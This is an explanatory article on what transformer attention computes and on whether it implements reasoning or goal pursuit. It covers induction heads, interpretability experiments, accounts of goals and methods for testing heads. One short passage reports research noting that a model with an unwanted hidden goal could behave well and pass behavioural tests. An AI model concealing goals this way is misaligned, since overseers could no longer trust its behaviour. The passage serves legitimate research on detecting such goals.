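# Whether transformer attention mechanisms implement reasoning or goal-directed behaviour

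## What a transformer's attention layers compute

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the squares of a chessboard, and computes something about each position in it. ChatGPT and Claude both run on transformers, and engineers have also used them to classify images, play chess and control robots. Their defining part is attention, the operation that moves information from one position to another. Researchers disagree about whether attention also reasons or pursues goals. Judging such a claim about a particular model first requires knowing what attention computes, and the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

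*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Earlier translation systems used attention mostly as an addition to a recurrent network, which works through a sentence one word at a time. The transformer dropped the recurrence and kept the attention. The term "attention" comes from psychology, where it refers to a faculty of people and animals, but the name is not evidence about how the mechanism works. Saying that a transformer "attends" to a word means that a formula gives the word a large weight. "Looks", "reads" and "copies" are also shorthand for calculations.

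### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The network then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. This list had 512 entries in the original 2017 transformer and can have tens of thousands in a large model. Attention on its own doesn't account for word order, so designers have to add information about each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine waves of different frequencies to the vectors. Many current models use rotary embeddings, which make the comparison between two tokens depend on their positions.

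The vectors then go up through a stack of blocks, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but which every later layer can read. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream after n blocks is a plain sum:

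hₙ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ)

Here h₀ is the original token vector. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, so a late layer can use what an early one added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, notes that the sum also lets researchers break a model's computation into contributions from individual components.

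An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. In the 2017 model, it multiplies the 512-number vector by a matrix to get 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 512. Setting negatives to zero allows the layer to compute things that no weighted sum can, such as a signal that appears only when two features are present together. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer, according to Elhage and colleagues. Barez and colleagues associate MLP layers with transforming features and retrieving facts, and attention with routing and combining information across positions.

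### The attention formula

Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run side by side, eight in the 2017 model. A head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three matrices learned in training. The first product is the query, which encodes what the position is looking for. The second is the key, which encodes what the position offers for matching, and the third is the value, which encodes what it passes on. Vaswani and colleagues write the rest in one line:

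Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and dₖ is the length of a key, which is 64 in the original transformer. For example, a head working at the third token of a text takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each of the three tokens so far, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The table shows the rest of the calculation, using value vectors of two entries to keep the sums short.

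| Token | Query · key | Divided by √64 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| Second | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The softmax is the step from the third column to the fifth: it raises e to each scaled score and divides by the total, here 11.11, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions:

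0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33)

A fourth learned matrix, the output matrix, maps this short vector back to the full width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at the third token.

Without the division by 8, the scores would be 16, 8 and 0, and the first token would get more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training changes the model very little when the scores going into the softmax are large.

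A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to put weight somewhere even when nothing matches. Elhage and colleagues saw heads fall back on the first token of the text in such cases, where the value vector is small and the head passes on almost nothing. A large weight can therefore have a negligible effect, which is one reason *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) warns that visible attention weights are not a causal explanation.

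Full attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Current models modify attention, mostly to save memory and computing time. In Llama 3, for example, groups of heads share keys and values. The scoring, softmax and mixing steps stay the same across these models.

### One forward pass, and many in a row

A language model learns by predicting the next token, so training would be worthless if the model had access to that token when predicting it. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, a fourth token in the example above would get a weight of zero however well its key matched. Information in such a model moves only rightwards along the text and upwards through the layers. Networks that receive their whole input at once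 can do without the mask, and the half of the original translation model that processed the source sentence did not use one.

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. At the end, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token, which are the only output of the pass. To write a sentence, a program outside the network picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

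A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and each layer's output can feed only the layers above it, which limits the number of sequential steps. Generating more tokens extends the chain of steps beyond this limit, because each chosen token goes back in at the bottom and passes through every layer again. Later positions can also read the internal states of earlier positions, but only at layers above the ones that produced them, so this does not lengthen the chain.

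Claims about what "attention" can do may concern a single head, one forward pass through the whole network, a model run repeatedly on its own output, or a model whose outputs change an environment that then changes its inputs. Evidence about one of these does not support claims about another without further argument. A chatbot that writes 200 tokens to solve a puzzle has run about 200 forward passes, each through all its attention heads and MLP layers, so its success is very weak evidence of what any one head did.

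### Where to look and what to copy

Within a head, the query and key matrices affect only the weights, and the value and output matrices affect only what the head passes on. Elhage and colleagues built their analysis on this separation. They multiply the matrices together in pairs, which reduces the output of a head at position i to

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ M xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and M is the value matrix multiplied by the output matrix. The weights A come from the query and key matrices alone. So a head has one part that determines where to look and another that determines what to copy, and a researcher can study each without the other.

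Elhage and colleagues justify the split with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record all its attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. In a model with only attention layers, and with layer normalisation again set aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, meaning a fixed weighted sum of what each token contributes. All the non-linearity in such a model therefore comes from computing the attention weights.

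The separation also limits what a head can express, which causes mistakes. Suppose a head in a one-layer model has learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current word is "in" or "at", the looking part finds the earlier "keep", and the copying part raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" based on "keep" alone. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of one-layer models. These models amount to large tables of word pairs and of triples like "keep … in mind", and most of their heads do little more than copy. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree.

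### Two heads in sequence: the induction head

Heads in successive layers can do more together, because one head's output to the residual stream can become part of a later head's query, key or value. The best-understood case is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models with two attention layers and no MLP layers. It continues repeated patterns, so given the sequence A B … A, where A and B are any tokens, it predicts B.

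If A is "Aunt" and B is "Sally", a previous-token head in the first layer attends mostly from "Sally" to "Aunt" and writes into the stream at "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt". In the second layer, the induction head computes its key at "Sally" from that stream, so the key contains this information. When "Aunt" appears again, the induction head's query there matches keys that mark "Aunt" as the preceding token. "Sally" therefore gets a high score and most of the weight. The copying part of the head then writes the identity of "Sally" into the stream at the second "Aunt", which raises the logit for "Sally" as the next token.

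No head in a one-layer model of the standard design can do this, because the key at "Sally" would contain only "Sally" and its position. The procedure also works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues fed their model a random string of tokens repeated three times, which would not have appeared in its training data, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. In 2021, this result and an analysis of the weights established that attention heads alone can carry out a small general algorithm, at least in toy models. In a later correction, the team reported that a programming error had affected one diagram and hidden some connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens, but the finding about the previous-token head's role did not change.

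Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then asked how much these heads contribute to a language model's ability to learn from its prompt. They tracked 34 transformers during training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same period. The models' predictions also changed in the way the mechanism implies, sometimes for the worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter", which the models became worse at predicting.

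Two things that happen together could share a third cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They modified the architecture so that each key could mix in the preceding token's key, which meant the model no longer needed a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models gained the in-context learning ability they otherwise lack. In small models, removing the induction heads removed much of this ability. The team rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

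That larger claim has not held up well for what most people mean by in-context learning, where a prompt gives a few worked examples of a task and the model completes a new case. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads, except those that also ranked among the top function vector heads, did about as little harm as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more on the 2022 measure, the gain from the 50th token to the 500th, so much of the conflict comes from using "in-context learning" for two different things. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector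 heads begin training as induction heads and later change, while none changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more abstract one.

The two-head account of the induction circuit is an idealisation. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a two-layer model whose circuit involves two previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token, and two induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed for a simplified task that the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

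Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025) looked for the mechanism in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". They found both steps. One set of heads carried "Aunt" forward to "Sally", and another carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt. But the matching was looser than in the toy models, because the later heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers deleted the "name of an aunt or uncle" signal from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts. This required changing roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, possibly because other heads compensate when one stops attending.

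### What a single head cannot do

Once its attention weights are set, a head multiplies every token it reads by the same matrix M and sums the results in proportion to those weights. It can average two numbers found at different positions, but it cannot multiply them together or change how it transforms one token based on what another contributes. Using one head's output as another's value does not remove these limits, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Any further transformation must come from the MLP layers, or from later heads whose queries and keys depend on the output of earlier layers. In some constructions, stacked attention layers use the second route to carry out steps of gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

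The matrix M can alter the information a head moves. Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku the French prompt for "the opposite of 'small' is", and the model answered with the French word for "big". A limited set of heads produced the change from "small" to "large" in response to a signal for "opposite" in their queries. When the researchers suppressed that signal, the model began to produce synonyms of "small".

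Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that fetched the letter "B" attended to it because the residual stream at option B carried a "correct answer" signal. When the researchers suppressed that signal and injected it at another option, they could shift the model's answer. These heads selected the option marked as correct, but earlier layers had to compare 1945 with the year the war ended first.

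## What would count as reasoning or as pursuing a goal

Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku was reasoning when it picked 1945 as the year the Second World War ended depends on what "reasoning" means. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers mostly judge reasoning in language models from behaviour, such as whether a model sustains a coherent chain of inferences or revises a conclusion when it gets new evidence. Claims about attention concern what happens inside the network, which such behaviour alone does not establish.

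### Three conditions for reasoning

"Which currency does Beethoven's native country use?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires finding one fact (Germany) and using it to find another (the euro). A model may produce the same answer, "euro", in different ways. It may recall the answer because its training text linked Beethoven directly to the euro. It may use a shortcut, a rule that often gives the right answer for the wrong reason, such as answering "euro" for every European composer. Or it may work out "Germany" and then find Germany's currency.

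Only the last route deserves the name of reasoning, and three conditions together separate it from the others:

- The model computes an intermediate result, here "Germany".
- The intermediate result causes the answer. If an experimenter replaces "Germany" with "Norway" inside the network, the answer should change to "krone".
- The procedure works on new cases, such as a question about the Norwegian composer Grieg when no training text connected Grieg with a currency.

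The causal condition matters because a model may represent "Germany" whenever Beethoven's name appears and still answer from recall. The question about Grieg reveals this shortcut because a model using it would answer "euro".

It is hard to guarantee that a case is new to a model trained on much of the internet, so some researchers build artificial tasks. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) used cellular automata, rows of cells in which a local rule determines each cell's next state from its neighbourhood. The test rules did not appear in training, so a network had to infer each rule from a short sequence of states and then apply it several times. Most architectures learned to predict the next state accurately, but performance dropped sharply as the number of steps grew. A model can therefore meet the conditions when a task takes one step but not when it takes four.

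The conditions are also easy to meet. The induction circuit computes an intermediate result ("the preceding token was 'Aunt'"), uses it to find the next token, and works on random strings, but few people would call repeating a phrase reasoning. Naming the procedure, the number of dependent steps and the range of inputs is more informative than saying that a model "reasons".

Some researchers would not use the word "reasoning" for language models at all. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, points out that the usual definitions of reasoning involve thinking logically and systematically, while training on next-token prediction does not enforce logic. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the current context and returns probabilities for the next token, and attributes its apparent logic to regularities in the training data. The Markov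 kernel description is correct, but it would also fit a theorem-proving program that reads a text of limited length and outputs the next token of a proof, so it can't show on its own that reasoning is absent.

Højer's proposed measurements are more useful. The first is how far a model's output probabilities move when a problem is changed in a way that preserves its logic, for example by swapping the names in a puzzle. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in one version and 0.7 in the other, with the rest on "no", the distance between the two distributions is 0.2. A perfectly consistent model would score 0. The second is how close to 1 the model puts the probability of a conclusion that follows by a rule of logic. These measurements quantify the condition about new cases. Højer grants that they would measure only how stable a model's outputs are, so they do not replace a causal test.

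Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* that models that write out steps, test them and revise them are reasoning, even without human understanding or experience of the world. They accept that this lack makes the process brittle. Much of their disagreement with Højer is about guarantees, since Højer looks for logic built into the mechanism, whereas they accept a learned behaviour that solves problems. The three conditions require a working mechanism, but not infallibility or understanding.

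Kempt and Lavie's argument relies on the model's written steps, which may have no effect on its answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that rewarding only correct final answers does not train a model to depend on its explanation, so it can continue to produce fluent explanations that don't affect its answers. To show that the written steps are part of the reasoning, researchers must change the steps and test whether the answer changes.

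### Goals as predictions of behaviour

Researchers disagree more widely about goals. One account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing a goal to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict what the system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The hypothesis "the mouse wants cheese" predicts each move with a softmax, the same function that produces attention weights, applied to the value of each move. An adjustable parameter sets how reliably the mouse acts on its goal. The score is the average log-probability of the mouse's moves under the best-fitting version of this hypothesis, minus the average under random guessing:

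(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always flees the cheese scores the same as one that always goes to it, because systematic avoidance counts as equally strong evidence of a goal. Success at an easy task scores lower. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a grid world, the score of an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) fell, because many other policies would also have reached the target.

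The goal-directedness score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way looks perfectly goal-directed if producing those responses counts as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. A useful test needs an outcome beyond the text, such as whether a flight gets booked. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations tested and can miss a goal that nobody thought to test for.

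Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on prior choices, including where to draw its boundary and which goals count as meaningful. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. A mouse in a maze may be after a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and if the maze has no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of seeking it as any other. Experimenters can distinguish some of these goals, for instance by swapping the cheese for other food. The objections are a good reason to state the rival goals and the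 environment before testing, but they don't make every attribution of a goal equally good.

A further difficulty is that a system may fail because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

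Suppose a model has to choose two blocks to build the tallest possible tower. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. To estimate the 18 cm, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements. They recorded the errors and simulated a builder that made the same errors but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

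Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. On a task that required planning and then building two equal towers, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they used the abilities they had.

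The method assumes that the model can work out how the subtasks fit together, since otherwise poor planning would look like a lack of motivation. It also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to favour short answers might score badly even if it pursued brevity well.

### Goals as internal causes

On a second account, a system has a goal if it contains a representation of an outcome and that representation causes its actions. To show that a maze-solving network has a goal in this sense, researchers would have to find where it encodes the exit's location, change the encoded location without changing the input, and see the network head for the new location. Finding the encoding is not enough, since the network may encode the exit's location only because the input contains it.

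Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue for studying internal representations alongside behaviour, partly because a system with an unwanted goal may behave well as long as good behaviour serves that goal. Such a system could pass any number of behavioural tests and still have the unwanted goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can, in general, identify a network's goals from its internals. Different systems may implement the same goal in different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Recognising a goal from raw weights across many separately trained networks is harder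 than what most interpretability researchers attempt. Researchers could still succeed in locating and changing a goal in the activations of a single network.

Their other objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese. An experiment on the mouse's internals would reveal a representation of yellow, and only facts about its surroundings would explain why it ends up with cheese. Similarly, the variable that researchers find in a neural network may be a proxy that stops matching the supposed goal in a new environment.

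### Goals as correction through feedback

The feedback account goes back to the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between a current state and a target. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed at a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement leads to no particular final state.

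They make the vague phrase "may interpret" more precise with negative feedback, in which behaviour is "controlled by the margin of error" between the current state and the goal and tends to reduce it. They also distinguish systems that predict from systems that do not. A cat predicts when it runs towards where the mouse is about to be, while an amoeba only follows a source to its current position.

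Two heaters show the difference that feedback makes. The first measures the room's temperature at each step and closes half the gap to 20 degrees, so a room at 16 degrees goes to 18, 19 and then 19.5. The second has no thermometer and follows a fixed schedule, adding 2 degrees, then 1, then 0.5, and then half the previous amount at each later step. After the third step, someone opens a window and the room suddenly loses 3 degrees. It loses no other heat.

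| Step | Heater with feedback | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Window opens | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 18.25 | 16.75 |
| 5 | 19.13 | 16.88 |
| 6 | 19.56 | 16.94 |

With the window open, the heater on a schedule will never get the room above 17 degrees. But the two heaters behaved identically until the window opened, so observing them under normal conditions could not have shown which one used feedback. Evidence of feedback has to come from how a system responds to disturbances such as the open window.

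Feedback can also widen the gap. If the device could cool as well as heat, and changed the temperature by two and a half times the gap, a room at 16 degrees would go to 26, then 11, then 33.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such growing swings to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass to their mouths.

The heater with feedback subtracts the temperature reading from 20, halves the result and adds that much heat. It has no memory and no internal loop. The loop runs through the room, because the heat changes the next reading. Alex Flint makes this point in *Feedback is central to agency*, which describes an agent as a device whose behaviour moves the larger system around it towards a target in a wide variety of environments. A car that follows hard-coded turns works only on the route its engineers planned for, while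 one with sensors can cope with traffic even if its controller is a purely feed-forward mapping from sensor readings to actions.

A forward pass through a transformer is also feed-forward, but a transformer can still be part of a goal-directed system. If it turns a robot's camera images into motor commands, the robot's movements change the next images, which creates a feedback loop through the world. This argument doesn't depend on attention, since an MLP layer or a few lines of ordinary code could also compute the heater's rule.

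Flint distinguishes such reactive systems from systems that search over an internal simulation. A reactive car moves a little to the left when another vehicle gets too close on the right. A searching car simulates the outcomes of many plans for the next few seconds, follows the best one, and repeats the process as new sensor readings arrive. Flint calls this a two-level system because the search itself moves towards a target, which is a good plan. But adaptive behaviour can be very sophisticated without search. A tree grows less where it gets no light, regrows lost limbs and shifts its roots when its water source moves, and as far as anyone knows it simulates nothing. Recovery from a disturbance is therefore evidence of feedback but not of search. To show that a system searches, researchers need to find predictions inside it of what alternative actions would lead to, and show that these predictions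 affect which action it takes.

### Language models as predictive agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares language models to the agents described by active inference. According to this theory from neuroscience, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces the error by either updating its model of the world or changing the world to fit the prediction. In the AXRP interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gives the example of a person who predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea and makes the prediction true by reaching for the cup. Some predictions, such as a normal body temperature, do not change in response to evidence, so they work as goals, like the heater's 20 degrees.

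Kulveit and colleagues liken a language model's training to perception and its outputs to actions. The outputs affect the world when people publish them, follow the advice in them or feed them into other software. In 2023, the researchers found no fast link from these effects back to the model. New generations of a model were trained only about once a year, and the consequences of one generation's actions mostly did not enter the training of the next. They expected this feedback to increase as model outputs ended up in later training data, developers fine-tuned models on user conversations, and models learned continuously while in use. They predicted that tighter feedback would make models more like agents, and that models might learn to change the world to match their predictions.

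The comparison helps locate the weak link, but the loop through training is only one of two. A coding agent that runs a test and reads the error message gets the result of its action within seconds, without any change to its weights. Kulveit and colleagues regard learning within the prompt and live web search as minimal versions of a closed loop. This may be enough for the feedback account, since the heater's rule does not change either. Their prediction about changing the world is more speculative. While a model trains on a fixed collection of text, its outputs cannot alter that text, so training does not reward making the world more predictable.

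### Thermostats, open-loop planners and weak heaters

A thermostat satisfies all three accounts. Its set temperature predicts what it does, turning the dial changes its behaviour to match, and it corrects errors. Many authors take this as a sign that the standards are too easy to meet. *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, so a definition based on returning to a preferred state cannot distinguish very different kinds of system. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes the thermostat because it only compares a temperature with a set value, without weighing what the situation means. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves agency for systems that deliberate using a model of the world.

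*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a stricter but still testable standard: an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools, the thermostat carries on as before and the room gets colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by this definition, but the thermostat and its designer together are, because the designer would have built it differently. The paper applies the same reasoning to a policy learned by trial and error and then frozen. Such a policy generally does not adapt, but the training process that produced it does. A language model with frozen weights may be an exception if it can notice from its input that, say, "left" now moves it right, and compensate. Reversing the model's controls is a practical way to test this.

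Someone who says a system pursues a goal may mean that it corrects errors, adapts when the consequences of its actions change, or searches a model of the world. These are different abilities, and evidence for error correction does not establish the other two. Identifying which ability is being claimed matters more than deciding whether a thermostat "really" has a goal.

An open-loop planner poses the opposite problem. It plans a course of action and carries it out without checking the results, so it would not recover when the window opened. Rosenblueth and colleagues give the natural example of a snake that strikes at a frog too fast to correct its movement by sight. They class the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. The two statements are compatible if a signal from the goal before the movement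 starts is enough to meet that requirement.

On this reading, an open-loop planner can have a goal, and researchers can detect it by changing the situation before the planner makes its plan. A planner told that the room is at 12 degrees would schedule increases of 4, 2 and 1 degrees, while the fixed schedule would still begin with 2. The same test applies to a language model that chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it.

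Limited ability can also hide a goal. Suppose a heater can add at most half a degree per step and the room loses one degree per step. The temperature falls steadily, as it would without a heater, and the only evidence of the heater's goal is its constant full output. Researchers who find that an agent fails a task should therefore check whether it could have succeeded, as Everitt and colleagues do, and whether its actions at least push toward the goal.

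### The evidence each claim needs

The table applies these standards to a single attention head, one forward pass, a model reading its own text, and a model acting in an environment.

| Level | To claim reasoning | To claim pursuit of a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | The head computes or moves an intermediate result; replacing that result in the head's output changes the answer as the procedure implies, including on new inputs. This supports a claim about one step. | The head carries information about an outcome, and changing that information redirects the model's choice. This shows a part in pursuing a goal, since a head alone has no feedback loop. |
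| Forward pass | The intermediate result is present before the answer; swapping it for another gives the matching answer; the procedure works on combinations absent from training. | Changing an internal representation of the outcome changes the output to suit. A claim of search also needs predicted results of alternatives that affect the choice. |
| Written text | Editing a written step changes the later steps and the answer accordingly, on new problems too. Fluent steps and a correct answer are not enough. | After an edit that throws the text off course, the model steers back towards the same outcome. A written statement of a goal is not enough. |
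| Acting agent | Conclusions drawn from observations change the actions, in unfamiliar environments too, and the model rather than an attached tool does the inference. | The agent recovers from disturbances and finds new routes to the same outcome, judged against its abilities. A stricter claim of agency also needs it to adapt when its actions have new effects. |

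## How to test whether an attention head does the work

GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and it is now a standard test case for methods that study individual heads. Evidence that a particular head picks out "Mary" can range from a picture of attention weights to an experiment that changes what the head passes to one other head. The simpler tests are good for finding candidate heads, but only tests that change the network can show that a head contributes to the answer.

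### Attention weights and the 2019 dispute

Inspecting attention weights takes almost no extra work because the model already computes them. They show which positions a head reads from, but not what information it copies or whether any later layer uses that information.

The dispute over how much attention weights explain began with models older than the transformer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied systems in which a recurrent network processed a text and a single attention layer then weighted the words. They reasoned that if the weights explained an output, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output. Neither prediction held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and the output's sensitivity to each word averaged about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect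 agreement. In one negative review, the model put a large weight on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that gave more weight to quite different words, such as "was", and left the output at 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative.

The recurrent network probably caused much of this, because it mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's vector before the attention step. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a layer that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers have the same problem above the first layer, where the vector at "was" may already contain information from "waste".

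Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each review, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A yes-or-no output is also easy to preserve when there are about 179 weights to adjust. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

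Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to give the same predictions with different attention weights, and found that the weights could not differ as much from the originals as in an earlier experiment. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On hospital records of diabetes, this network scored 0.75 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal weights. On records of anaemia, the original and alternative weights did equally well. Some tasks hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, forcing equal weights lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

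Attention weights can contain real information about which words matter and still fail to identify what caused an output. Researchers now use the weights to form a hypothesis, then test it by intervening. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), for example, describes shifting 16 to 24 per cent of the attention in text-generating models and checking whether their behaviour changes as predicted. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) measured the gap between weight and effect in an experimental transformer that also assigns weights to its own earlier layers. One source had less than half the weight of another, but removing it did five times as much damage.

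### Probes and the logit lens

A probe tests whether a model's internal vectors contain a piece of information. To find out whether GPT-2 small represents the fact that "John" is a repeated name, a researcher would collect the model's vectors for many sentences, label each one "repeated" or "not repeated", and train a small classifier on them. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain the information in a form the classifier can use. This takes labelled examples but little computing.

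A probe may detect information that the model never uses, such as that "Mary" is usually a woman's name. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from simpler information. Training the same probe on random labels, or on an untrained network, helps to expose this problem.

The logit lens, which needs no training, multiplies the residual stream partway through the network by the matrix that normally produces the final logits. The result shows which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. Researchers can apply the same matrix to the output of a single head. If "Mary" gets a high score, the head directly raises the model's score for that answer.

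The lens can miss information stored in a form that only later layers can read. It also misses heads that work indirectly, such as one that determines the answer by controlling where another head attends, without itself raising the score of any name. A promising intermediate prediction doesn't prove much either, because later layers may cancel it.

### Removing a head

Ablation removes a head's output and measures how much worse the model does. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, calls such causal methods the gold standard for locating a function, but notes that they require a lot of computation. Testing every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 extra forward passes per prompt.

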